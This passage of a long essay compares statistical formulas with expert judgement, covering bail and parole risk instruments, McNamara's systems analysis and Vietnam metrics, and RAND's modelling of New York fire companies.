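Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency. An expert may give different forecasts for the same facts, depending on her mood, the previous case and which details she happens to notice. This variation adds errors even if she weighs the facts sensibly on average.

The weights matter surprisingly little. Burgess gave every fact the same weight, and the criminologists Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck objected almost at once that some facts distinguish violators from other parolees much better than others do. In 1931, George Vold tested the objection by scoring the men in 1,192 Minnesota cases with and without weights. The two sets of scores ranked the men in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.92. Ohlin later found that a table with 12 items of the kind Burgess used predicted as well as one with all 21.

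In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued more generally that a formula with equal weights often predicts nearly as well as one with the best statistical weights, and better than experts do. Favourable facts tend to occur together. A man who gains points for steady work will often gain them for a short criminal record too, so shifting weight from one to the other barely changes his rank. Weights fitted to one group of prisoners also reflect chance patterns in that group, which do not recur in the next. Dawes held that experts contribute most by choosing which facts the formula should include.

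Courts still use formulas much like Burgess's. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a prominent American bail instrument, scores nine factors, chiefly age and criminal history, with weights that its makers apparently rounded to whole numbers. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that most risk instruments in use are of this traditional kind, and that the evidence that machine learning predicts crime better is mixed. They cite a review of six bail instruments with AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen defendant who goes on to misbehave has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen one who does not. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1. These formulas would therefore rank about one in every three or four such pairs in the wrong order.

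Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who admired the intuition of fireground commanders, agreed in a joint 2009 paper that experts can develop trustworthy intuition under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict outcomes, and the expert must have long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Parole boards fall far short of the second condition. Board members learn years later, if at all, whether a released prisoner reoffended, and they never learn what a prisoner they kept in would have done if released. The failures they remember are all releases, which may teach them to be harsh, whether or not harshness improves their forecasts.

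Laboratory experiments support the condition about feedback. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked members of the public to predict reoffending from short descriptions and told them after each answer whether they had been right. The participants did about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk instrument. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that people were considerably less accurate in later experiments without immediate feedback.

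### Broken legs

Meehl described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. If a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, an observer who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it and predict that he will stay at home. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in the data. This is a good argument for allowing overrides, but it applies to fewer cases than people often think. Unlike a broken leg, a defendant's apparent remorse is hard to verify, and people may disagree about its effect.

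When a judge overrides a formula's yes-or-no forecasts, she increases the number of correct forecasts only if more than half of her overrides are right. Suppose the formula is right in 700 of 1,000 cases, and she overrides it in 200 of them and is right in 80. Because there are only two possible answers, the formula was wrong in those 80 cases and right in the other 120. Her overrides therefore add 80 correct forecasts and remove 120, and the total falls from 700 to 660. In general, if she makes *n* overrides and a share *p* of them are right, the number of correct forecasts changes by *n*(2*p* − 1).

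The judge in this example has some skill at spotting where the formula is weak, since it was right in 60% of the cases she overrode and 72.5% of those she left alone. Her overrides still made the results worse, because reversing a formula that is right 60% of the time gives the right decision only 40% of the time. A judge in her position could easily come away believing in her overrides, since she would remember 80 cases in which she was right and the formula was wrong.

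The break-even point depends on how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other, which is a value judgment. If a harmful release is three times as bad as a needless detention, a judge who overrides a recommendation to release needs to be right only a little more than a quarter of the time.

### An algorithm on the New York bench

Bail data don't show what jailed defendants would have done if released, a gap researchers call the selective labels problem. A judge may have jailed a defendant because of something the data omit, such as a gang tattoo. Jailed defendants would then be more dangerous than released defendants who look the same in the data. Using the released defendants' outcomes to fill the gap would therefore make an algorithm that proposed to free the jailed ones look better than it was.

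*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) partly solves this problem with data from New York City, where some judges are more lenient than others and chance largely determines who hears a case. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and a strict judge releases 800 of a similar 1,000. The researchers can use the algorithm to pick out the 100 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900 and treat them as jailed. They then compare the remaining 800 with the strict judge's 800, and they know how everyone in both groups behaved. This does not help with defendants whom even lenient judges jail, so for them the researchers tested a range of assumptions.

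The simulations in "Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" suggested that a bail algorithm could cut crime, measured mainly as failure to appear in court, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. Alternatively, it could cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Either change could also reduce racial disparities. No court used the algorithm to decide whom to release.

The study's findings about the judges depend less on the simulation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe how release rates levelled off among the riskiest defendants, so that judges treated very dangerous people much like moderately dangerous ones. Strict judges jailed extra people from the whole range of risk rather than concentrating on the worst risks. Judges seem to have given too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people who faced a minor charge and jailing low-risk people who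 faced a serious one. Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions, with no information about how defendants behaved later, and it reduced crime more than the judges did. The most likely explanation is that the judges were inconsistent in their decisions.

Ashesh Rambachan analysed the same data in 2024 with weaker assumptions about judges' aims. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Using the algorithm in place of judges only in the kinds of case where they made such mistakes improved outcomes, but the benefit of replacing every decision depended on how one weighs jail against crime. His result supports a narrower use of the algorithm than the 2018 percentages might suggest.

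### Ninety per cent of the judges

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested whether bail judges in an American city improved on an algorithm's recommendations by overriding them. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge could not look better simply by jailing more people. 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness.

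The successful judges appear to have used facts that the algorithm lacked. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the researchers compared the two groups using further details from the case reports. The better judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The weaker ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did little to predict misconduct. The study included only 62 judges, so the findings about the best ones are based on very few people. Still, they suggest that a court could record overrides and leave discretion with the judges whose overrides turn out well. A simpler option would be to add the useful facts to the formula.

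### When judges see the score

A formula that outperforms judges in a simulation may change little when judges use it in practice. In 2011, Kentucky passed a law that made a risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions, with the aim of jailing fewer people without reducing public safety. The economist and legal scholar Megan Stevenson examined more than a million criminal cases and found that judges changed the way they set bail, but the share of defendants they released rose only slightly. Even this change faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also increased.

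The form of the advice affects judges' decisions. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that judges responded even though the risk predictions had not changed. In Albright's interpretation, a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. Presumably a judge who followed official advice is in less trouble if the defendant she released commits a crime.

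A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) at first hearings, where a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature or require cash bail. Cases were randomly assigned to determine whether the judge saw the PSA's scores and recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data from 1,891 cases. The judge's decision agreed with the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 75.5% when the judge had. The advice therefore changed some decisions, but the researchers found no significant improvement in their accuracy. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and colleagues, 2020), an earlier analysis of the same trial, found tentative signs that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter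 for men with high scores.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the PSA's recommendations had replaced the judge's decisions. The formula would have done worse, requiring cash bail from many more people who would have behaved well without it. They repeated the exercise with Llama 3, a language model, which was also harsher than the judge.

This result does not necessarily contradict the New York results, because the comparisons differ. In cases where the judge had not seen the PSA's recommendation, the PSA recommended cash bail 36% of the time and the judge imposed it 25% of the time. Any rule that requires bail more often will tend to require it unnecessarily more often. The local officials who set the thresholds for turning risk scores into recommendations may have made them too strict, even if the scores ranked defendants well. Angelova and colleagues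 removed this difference in strictness by holding the release rate constant. The Wisconsin trial is therefore strong evidence against using that particular rule to decide bail, but weaker evidence about whether judges rank risks better than formulas.

Whether the judge or the PSA is preferable also depends on how heavily each kind of mistake counts. For failure to appear, the judge was clearly preferable only if an unnecessary demand for bail counted at least 1.63 times as heavily as a missed failure to appear. For new violent crime, which followed in only 5% of cases, the judge was preferable even if an unnecessary demand counted about a third as heavily as a missed crime. The trial does not clearly show which is preferable if a violent crime counts a hundred times as heavily as an unnecessary demand for bail.

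### Arrests, race and a judge's other aims

Most formulas predict arrest or conviction, because nobody has a record of all crimes. Police never hear of many offences, and a man in a heavily policed district is more likely to be arrested than someone who does the same things elsewhere. A formula trained on arrests will therefore partly predict policing, and a large sample will not correct this. Failure to appear is a better outcome for testing formulas, because the court records who appears. The main New York results use this outcome, so the problem affects them less. Parole violations fall in between, because a supervising officer can overlook a breach. Defendants can do little to manipulate the scores, as they cannot change their age or record, but prosecutors choose the charges that some scores use.

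When racial groups have different rearrest rates, no formula can, except in special cases, make a high-risk label equally accurate in each group and also produce the same error rates in each. Better data would not remove this problem. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in one group will be rearrested, and 200 of 1,000 in another. A formula labels 500 people in the first group high-risk, of whom 300 are rearrested, and 200 in the second, of whom 120 are. In both groups, 60% of the people labelled high-risk are rearrested. But the formula wrongly labels 200 of the 500 people in the first group who are not rearrested, or 40%, and 80 of the 800 in the second, or 10%.

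A judge who forecasts with the same accuracy faces the same conflict, though it is harder to see because she publishes no error rates. Her discretion also does not reliably protect the disadvantaged group. Albright found that judges followed lenient recommendations unevenly, which widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. The objection to the formula is strongest when the difference in arrest rates comes from policing, because the formula then carries an earlier injustice into the next decision.

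Judges also pursue aims that a risk score leaves out. New York bail is a favourable setting for a formula because, as *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) describes, the decision there depends on a forecast of whether the defendant will appear. In sentencing, a judge must also consider how much punishment the crime deserves. In Virginia, which gave judges a risk score for sentencing, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that age, marital status and employment helped to explain departures towards leniency. A judge may reasonably think that a nineteen-year-old is likely to offend again but is also less to blame than a man of forty. If she spares him prison because he is less to blame, a researcher who assesses her decisions only by reoffending will record a mistake.

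Some of the other aims are harder to defend. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive partisan election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. They resumed their usual practice shortly afterwards, and the rate of misconduct before trial had barely changed.

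## The Pentagon and Vietnam: systems analysis in place of military judgement

No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so nobody can check a forecast about one the way a court can check, within months, whether a released defendant came back. When Robert McNamara became American Secretary of Defense in January 1961, his civilian analysts took this as a reason to defer less to officers' experience. One of them, the economist Alain Enthoven, reportedly told a general that he had fought as many nuclear wars as the general had. That was true, but it also meant that neither man had the feedback that trustworthy intuition requires. The argument was much weaker in Vietnam, where officers had combat experience. The war's most notorious number, the body count, also came from the military command rather than the analysts.

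### The budgets McNamara inherited

In the 1950s the president set a ceiling on defence spending, and the Army, Navy and Air Force each received a share that changed little from year to year. Each service then decided what to buy, largely on its officers' judgement. The Army stocked up for a long war, while the Air Force expected a short nuclear one and gave bombers priority over the transport aircraft the Army would need. The budget listed pay, procurement and construction one year at a time, so the Secretary of Defense could not easily see what a fleet of missiles would cost over its life.

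The officers had real expertise, but they also had a stake in the outcome. An admiral may know more about submarines than any economist and still be a poor judge of whether the country needs submarines more than bombers. *How much is enough*, Enthoven and Smith's history of the reforms, has a chapter on the question "Why independent analysts?".

Many of the analysts came from RAND, a research organisation that had grown through Air Force contracts. Enthoven and Rowen (1961) explained their approach to professional economists in *Defense Planning and Organization* while they still worked there. By 1959 RAND was also lecturing senior officers on systems analysis, so the military knew about the method, but its practitioners were still unpopular. American Heritage attributes this partly to the youth and "occasional lack of tact" of McNamara's civilian analysts, known as the "Whiz Kids". Thomas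 White, a former Air Force chief of staff, wrote in 1963 that he distrusted the "tree-full-of-owls type" of defence intellectual.

### From an objective to a five-year plan

Charles Hitch, another RAND economist, became the Pentagon's comptroller and introduced the Planning, Programming and Budgeting System (PPBS). In Horvath's account, PPBS was the third stage in American ideas of good government. Reformers had first wanted honesty, then efficiency, and by the 1960s they wanted officials to compare alternatives.

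Under program budgeting, Hitch's staff started with an objective, such as being able to retaliate after a surprise attack. They then put everything that served this objective into one "program package", whichever service owned it. The package for strategic forces held the Air Force's bombers and silo-based Minuteman missiles, along with the Navy's submarine-launched Polaris missiles. Weapons that had belonged to separate budgets now competed with each other. The staff counted each weapon's full cost, including development and years of operation.

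Next the analysts listed ways to meet the objective and compared them by cost-effectiveness analysis, which sets the cost of each option against how much of the objective it achieves. This method measures the effect in its own units, such as the number of warheads that survive an attack, whereas cost-benefit analysis would have required the analysts to put a price on deterrence.

While preparing the 1968 budget, McNamara made such a comparison in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*. He gave the ten-year cost, in millions of dollars, of a thousand pounds of missile payload (the warheads and other equipment a missile carries).

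| Payload counted | Minuteman II | Polaris A-3 |
|---|---|---|
| All in the inventory | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| On alert and reliable | 6.2 | 31.8 |
| Surviving a light Soviet attack | 6.9 | 31.8 |
| Surviving a heavy Soviet attack | 62.0 | 31.8 |

In the first row, Minuteman cost less than a third as much as Polaris, so a planner who looked only at that row would buy it. After a heavy attack it cost almost twice as much, because most of the silos would be destroyed while the submarines were safe at sea. If a share *s* of the Minuteman force survives, each surviving unit costs 6.2/*s*. This equals the Polaris figure of 31.8 when *s* is about 0.195, so Minuteman was the better purchase if more than about a fifth of the missiles survived. The figures imply that 90% would survive the light attack and 10% the heavy one. Officers could not have derived the break-even point from experience, but the choice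 still depended on a guess about how many accurate missiles the Soviet Union would build.

In the final step, McNamara's decisions went into a plan that projected costs five years ahead, and the first year became the budget request. He explained his choices to the president in long memoranda. An early one, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, covered the missiles and aircraft the country would need from 1963 to 1967.

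### How many warheads are enough

The best-known product of this system is a table estimating the damage that given numbers of warheads would do to the Soviet Union. It supported the doctrine of "assured destruction", under which the United States would deter an attack by keeping the ability to destroy the attacker's society even after being struck first. The Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, which McNamara sent to President Johnson in December 1964, contains an early version. It assumes one-megaton warheads, a Soviet population of 240 million and limited protection from fallout. The last column here is calculated from the deaths.

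| Warheads delivered | Deaths (millions) | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed | Extra deaths per extra 100 warheads (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 10% | 50% | 25 |
| 200 | 46 | 19% | 65% | 21 |
| 400 | 68 | 28% | 74% | 11 |
| 800 | 94 | 39% | 77% | 6.5 |
| 1,200 | 109 | 45% | 79% | 3.8 |
| 1,600 | 118 | 49% | 80% | 2.3 |

The returns diminish because the first warheads go to the biggest cities. The hundred largest Soviet cities held about a quarter of the population and almost two-thirds of the industry. Beyond 400 warheads, doubling the attack destroys only another 3% of industry.

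The table does not show how much destruction is enough to deter. McNamara conceded in the memorandum that nobody could answer this precisely, and then assumed that killing about a quarter of the Soviet population, or 55 million people, and destroying more than two-thirds of industry would be enough. Interpolating between the table's figures gives about 280 warheads for that level of damage. In their book, Enthoven and Smith give a lower standard of 20 to 25% of the population and half of industry. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* quotes their description of this standard as a "judgment reached by the Secretary of Defense", which the president, Congress and apparently the public accepted. A flattening curve is a reason to stop buying warheads only for someone who already thinks the damage at that point is sufficient. An official who believed Soviet leaders would accept 68 million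 deaths could point out that another 400 warheads would kill 26 million more.

The estimates also depended on assumptions about the Soviet Union. If it built fallout shelters nationwide, 400 warheads would kill 51 million people instead of 68 million, and killing 68 million would take nearly 700. In the later version in Enthoven and Smith's book, the first 100 warheads kill 37 million people, 50 percent more than in the 1964 version. Both versions show the same flattening, so the shape of the curve is better evidence than any single entry.

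The country also bought a much larger force than the warhead numbers in the table. The table counts only warheads that arrive. Planners needed a large margin because some missiles would be destroyed on the ground, some would fail and others might meet defences. The size of that margin was again a judgement. In his public speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara put the American force at 1,000 Minuteman launchers, 656 Polaris launchers and about 600 bombers. The part of the force on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, over five times the 400 that he thought would destroy a third of the Soviet population.

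One official doubted that the analysis had determined the size of the missile force. In a comment, since published by the Office of the Historian, on the Pentagon's proposals of August 1963, he noted that the planned number of missiles had hardly changed in three years, although the reasons for it had. McNamara had justified about 2,000 missiles in 1961 by the need to attack Soviet forces, then stressed limiting damage to the United States in 1962 and assured destruction in 1963. Meanwhile, the list of Soviet targets had become shorter. The official suspected that the figure was McNamara's estimate of the minimum the services would accept, and predicted that Enthoven would answer the criticism by changing the rationale and keeping the numbers.

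He also attacked the case for 1,200 Minuteman missiles instead of 950, which would cost about $1 billion more over five years. Under expected conditions, the larger force would kill 71% of the Soviet population and the smaller one 68%. With no Minutemen, the other forces would still kill 47%. The larger force mattered only if six things all went wrong, and he put the chance of that at 1 in 64 if each was as likely as not. He assumed the six were independent, but they may not have been, since a Soviet government that built more missiles than expected might well build better defences too. But he was right that the same analysis could support either number.

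The analysis was too coarse to choose between 950 and 1,200 missiles, but it was good enough to reject several thousand. *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Taylor* describes how McNamara compared his own proposed force with the highest proposals from the individual services, by the percentage of Soviet targets each would destroy. The extra weapons added little to that percentage.

Some officers had reached similar figures without the new system. According to Brookings' *How Much Was Enough*, Admiral Arleigh Burke believed that 232 warheads would destroy the Soviet Union, and General Maxwell Taylor said in 1960 that "a few hundred" missiles would deter it. Burke was promoting the Navy's submarines and Taylor came from the Army, so both had reasons to keep the Air Force's missile force small. Military judgement did not inherently require thousands of missiles. The services gave the Secretary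 conflicting judgements, and he had no common basis for choosing among them.

### Counting the dead

The war in Vietnam had no front line whose movement could show who was winning. The American command in Saigon pursued attrition, trying to kill enemy soldiers faster than North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the South, could replace them. Its main indicator of progress was the body count. After a fight, a unit counted or estimated the enemy dead and reported the number to its headquarters, which added it to other units' counts and passed the total up the chain of command.

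Even honest soldiers would have found it difficult to count the enemy dead accurately. They seldom wanted to search a jungle under fire, the enemy carried away many of its dead, and two units could report the same bodies. Often nobody could tell whether a dead man without a weapon had been a guerrilla or a farmer. Units also supplied their own counts, and their commanders had a strong reason to choose the higher figure. An officer typically led a battalion for about six months, his superiors compared his kills with those of other battalions, and his next promotion could depend on the result.

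During operation "Speedy Express" in the Mekong Delta in 1968–69, the 9th Infantry Division reported almost 11,000 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons, about one for every fifteen bodies. The Army's inspector general later concluded that civilian casualties might have numbered between 5,000 and 7,000. If so, the pressure for a high count not only falsified the records but also encouraged units to kill people they should have left alone, which is the distortion of the underlying work that Campbell warned about.

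For *The War Managers* (1977), the retired general Douglas Kinnard surveyed Army generals who had served in Vietnam, and 61% of those who answered said that the body count was often inflated. The historian Guenter Lewy reports that defence officials thought the totals should be cut by about 30%. Neither figure comes from an independent count, so the true size of the error is unknown.

Enthoven's office raised a more basic doubt. In 1967 its analysts studied a sample of firefights and found that the enemy had started most of them. The enemy could therefore limit its losses by fighting less often, and sending more American troops would do little to increase those losses. On this argument, even a perfect body count would have been a poor guide to progress. Losses also had to be compared with the enemy's ability to find recruits, which was equally uncertain. That same year the command in Saigon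 and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) were arguing over whether to include part-time militia in the estimate of enemy strength.

Enthoven used the analysis to oppose a request for large reinforcements. But his office had no responsibility for strategy in Vietnam, and Enthoven and Smith argue that the war suffered from too little analysis. They had an interest in saying so, but the firefight study supports them. Systems analysts were mostly not to blame for the body count, although McNamara's enthusiasm for statistics surely encouraged the commanders who supplied them.

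### Grading the hamlets

A second indicator, the Hamlet Evaluation System, was meant to measure how far the South Vietnamese government controlled the countryside. From 1967, an American adviser in each district graded its hamlets every month, giving each hamlet a letter from A to E on each of eighteen indicators, half about security and half about development. A computer in Saigon averaged the letters and combined the results for more than 12,000 hamlets. Hamlets under Viet Cong control received a V. Officials usually described the population of A, B and C hamlets as relatively secure.

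Averaging the scores could hide poor security, which mattered most. A hamlet might score D on all nine security indicators because guerrillas came at night, but B on all nine development indicators because it had a new school and a clinic. With A worth 5 points and E worth 1, its average would be 3, or C, and its residents would count as relatively secure, though an adviser who knew the hamlet would probably not call it safe.

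Advisers also had to grade places they seldom saw. A district might have fifty hamlets, few advisers spoke Vietnamese, and much of their information came from the district chief, whose own reputation depended on the grades. An adviser who reported a decline might seem to be reporting his own failure. In 1970 the Americans revised the grading system to reduce this problem. Advisers now answered detailed factual questions, and the computer turned the answers into a score using weights the advisers did not know. This made it harder to aim for a particular grade, though advisers could still slant their answers.

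At the end of 1967 the hamlet grading system rated about two-thirds of the population as living in relatively secure areas. Weeks later, in the Tet offensive, communist forces attacked more than a hundred towns and cities. The offensive damaged confidence in all official measures of progress, but it is weaker evidence against the hamlet grades than it seems, because the attackers aimed mainly at towns. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, told an audience in Washington in November 1967 that the end was coming into view. His judgement was no better than the statistics, and it drew on some of the same reports.

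Scholars have since found the data useful for some purposes. In 2009 the political scientists Stathis Kalyvas and Matthew Kocher used them to study which hamlets suffered violence. In 2018 the economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin used the fact that the revised system's computer calculated a fine-grained score and then rounded it to a whole number. They compared hamlets just above and just below the rounding points, which were almost identical in security but received different grades. Although nobody had made the score a rule for choosing targets, the hamlets that were rounded down received more bombing, and the bombing increased Viet Cong activity there.

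RAND returned to the subject during the war in Afghanistan with Connable's *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012), which took Vietnam and Afghanistan as its two main cases and concluded that centralised, quantitative assessment does not work in the unpredictable setting of a counterinsurgency. A summary in Small Wars Journal, also titled *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012), attributes the problem to "overreliance on aggregated quantitative" data. Connable's alternative, contextual assessment, keeps each local commander's account together with the circumstances that explain it. A rise in attacks might mean that the enemy is gaining ground in one district but that troops have finally entered enemy territory in another, and a headquarters that adds the two figures together loses this distinction.

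Another article in Small Wars Journal draws almost the opposite lesson from Connable's. It argues that after thirteen years in Afghanistan, senior commanders were misjudging their campaign and should adopt something like the Hamlet Evaluation System. The two positions are closer than they look, because a system that sends an adviser to ask the same questions in every village each month can produce a good deal of local knowledge. Connable's objection applies most strongly to what headquarters then does with the answers.

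### Civilian agencies, 1965 to 1971

Long before these doubts spread, President Johnson had judged the Pentagon's budgeting system a success, and in August 1965 he ordered most large civilian agencies to adopt it. They had to state their objectives, analyse alternative programs and submit multi-year plans to the Bureau of the Budget, the president's budget office.

A department that runs schools or welfare offices faces harder questions than one choosing between two missiles, because its objectives are in dispute and often nobody knows what its programs achieve. Most agencies also had few people trained to do the analysis. Congress kept voting money under the old headings, so officials prepared one set of figures for the president's analysts and another for the committees that funded them. Many of the new documents had little influence on either group. In June 1971 the budget office, by then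 the Office of Management and Budget, dropped the requirement in a routine set of instructions. In "A Death in the Bureaucracy" (1973), the budgeting scholar Allen Schick concluded that the system had failed because it never became part of the routine by which agencies made their budgets.

### What the critics said

The political scientist Charles Lindblom had stated the theoretical objection before McNamara took office. In "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959), he argued that officials cannot rank all their values, list every alternative or trace all the consequences. They do better to compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one and correct their mistakes as they go. People can often agree on such a step without agreeing on its purpose, as one senator may support a new road for trade and another for defence. Lindblom also thought rivalry between agencies was useful,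 because each would defend a value the others neglected.

This describes much of government well, but it fits the missile problem less well. In 1961 the United States had almost no modern missile force to adjust by small steps, and a mistake about deterrence might have left nobody alive to correct it. The fixed budget shares for each service in the 1950s were also a form of incremental choice, and they had left the Army without enough aircraft to carry it. Lindblom's point about rivalry applies better to Vietnam, where arguments between the CIA and the military command exposed weaknesses in the figures that neither would have disclosed on its own.

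Aaron Wildavsky, who studied how budgets are made, objected to program budgeting but valued good analysis, as the title of his 1969 article "Rescuing Policy Analysis from PPBS" suggests. He argued that a budget settles whose preferences prevail, and that rearranging its headings cannot make this a technical question. The Pentagon had begun with years of RAND research and a pool of skilled analysts. In his view, requiring every agency to analyse everything every year without these advantages would produce paperwork and discredit the useful studies along with the rest. The experience of the civilian agencies largely supports his view.

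Ida Hoos, a sociologist at Berkeley, examined what happened when the method moved to social problems. In *Systems Analysis in Public Policy* (1972) she discussed the contracts that California gave to aerospace companies in the mid-1960s to study crime, waste, transport and government information. The engineers knew how to model a system but little about, say, policing. They had to decide where the "system" began and ended, and tended to leave out what they could not measure. She thought that their reputation from weapons work had won them a trust in these fields that they had not earned. (RAND's later work for New York City is another attempt to apply such methods to a public service.)

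Enthoven replied to critics that analysis should inform judgement and was never meant to replace it. The record of the missile decision gives him considerable support. In a 1964 memorandum to Johnson, McNamara described how far to insure against uncertainty as one of the hardest choices, and added that "no mechanical rule can substitute for such judgment". The standard of destruction was itself a judgement that someone had made and someone else could have rejected.

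The reply is a less complete account of who held power. An officer who disagreed with the analysts now had to argue from their assumptions and in their units, and this favoured whatever those units measured. Much of the judgement had moved from the services to the Secretary's office. If the sceptical official of 1963 was right, the analysis was partly a way to defend numbers that McNamara had chosen for other reasons.

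### The system since the 1960s

The Defense Department kept the system when civilian agencies gave it up. In 1969 Melvin Laird, the second defense secretary after McNamara, let the services take the lead again in proposing programs, within spending ceilings, and the civilian analysts reviewed their proposals. In 2003 the department added a review of how it spent the money and renamed the system Planning, Programming, Budgeting and Execution (PPBE).

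By then the usual complaint about PPBE was that it was slow. Congress set up the bipartisan Commission on PPBE Reform in the defence act for fiscal year 2022. After two years of work, the commission recommended "significant reform" in its *Final Report* (2024). Its *Final Report Fact Sheet* records more than 400 interviews and 28 recommendations. The main one, according to Joint Base San Antonio, was to replace PPBE with a new Defense Resourcing System. The commissioners wanted strategy to drive spending in a "more rigorous, joint, and analytically informed way", which is close to what Hitch had promised in 1961. They also proposed better analysis and better training for the staff who do it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *PPBE Reform Commission Final Report Recommendations*.

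The department had begun carrying out the commission's thirteen interim recommendations before the final report appeared. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, co-chair Robert Hale told reporters that the department could act on many of the others immediately, although full reform might take up to five years. AEI's *Durable Defense* (2026) is generally pessimistic about such efforts, because incentives inside the Pentagon favour continuity and earlier reforms have not lasted.

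In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a change that gives more weight to individual judgement. Each new "portfolio acquisition executive" is responsible for a group of weapons programs and can trade cost, schedule and performance against one another without months of approvals. McHale (2026), in *Positive feedback for DoD's PAE initiative*, quotes an executive at a defence supplier who says the change is making a big difference. Suppliers naturally welcome faster decisions, and his praise is not yet evidence that the decisions are better.

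The five-year plan has also become less certain. The administration requested $1.5 trillion for national defence in fiscal year 2027, a 42% increase, according to the Department of Defense's *Honorable Jay Hurst and Lt. Gen. Steven Whitney Hold Press Briefing*. Before the request came out, Defense Daily's *Official* (2026) reported that Hurst, the acting comptroller, would not commit to including a five-year spending projection.

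## New York's fire companies: a model for deciding which to close

In 1968 RAND took systems analysis from the Defense Department to New York's city government. John Lindsay, the mayor since 1966, had promised reform, and his budget director, Frederick Hayes, was alarmed at how fast crime, drug use, fire alarms and rubbish were growing. RAND wanted work outside defence. The city and RAND set up the New York City-RAND Institute, whose most successful project was for the Fire Department. The city used the project's models to help decide which fire companies to close in the 1970s, while fires were destroying much of the South Bronx. Critics have blamed the models for those fires, but there is stronger evidence that the models left out important factors than that they caused the fires.

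### Twice as many alarms

A fire company is a crew with its vehicle, usually an engine that pumps water or a ladder truck, and New York had about 375 of them. Alarms rose from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968, according to Green and Kolesar (2004), in *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science*, while the department's resources barely grew. Some companies answered more than 8,000 alarms a year, or nearly one an hour. Higher wages were also pushing operating costs up by more than 20% a year. (Peter Kolesar was one of the modellers, so the article is partly an assessment of his own work.)

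The department first wanted a new communications system, because its telegraph bells dated from the days of horse-drawn engines. The researchers came to think that the location of fire companies and the number sent to each alarm mattered more. They rode to fires, slept in firehouses and sat beside the dispatchers. They also spent months cleaning up five years of punched cards that nobody had analysed.

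Their first major product was a computer simulation, described in Carter and Ignall's *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations* (1970). An analyst gave the program a series of fires and a rule for sending companies to them, then compared the response times with those under another rule. This let the department test policies that would have been too dangerous to try on real fires.

### The second busiest engine in the city

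In July 1967 the department put a new company, Engine 85, in the same Bronx firehouse as the overworked Engine 82, expecting to halve the older company's work. In 1968 Engine 82 was still the busiest company in the city, and Engine 85 was the second busiest. This puzzled the department until the simulation explained it.

The rising number of alarms was part of the reason, but so were the dispatching rules. Dispatchers had to send three engines and two ladder trucks to each alarm if they could, and at least one of each if they could not. On a summer evening about half the companies in the Bronx might be out already, so many alarms got a single engine. Once Engine 85 existed, dispatchers sent it as the second or third engine, often to a trash fire or a false alarm that needed only one. The new company therefore increased the total number of trips, although the department had expected it to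 take over some of the existing ones. This explanation comes from a 1974 RAND report, as quoted in *"The Fires..." by Joe Flood*, Wolfe's rebuttal of Flood's book. Wolfe is a relative of John O'Hagan, the department's chief at the time.

Firefighters knew they were exhausted, but it was harder for them to see that two sensible rules, applied across a whole borough, were wasting the relief they had been given. The remedy was "adaptive response", in which dispatchers initially sent fewer companies to alarms that were likely to be minor.

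### Travel time and the square root

The department's aim was to save lives and property, but the modellers judged its policies mainly by response time. In reasoning from 1975 quoted by Thomson (2012), they presumed that faster responses would mean fewer deaths and less damage, "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown". The construct validity of everything that followed depended on that presumption.

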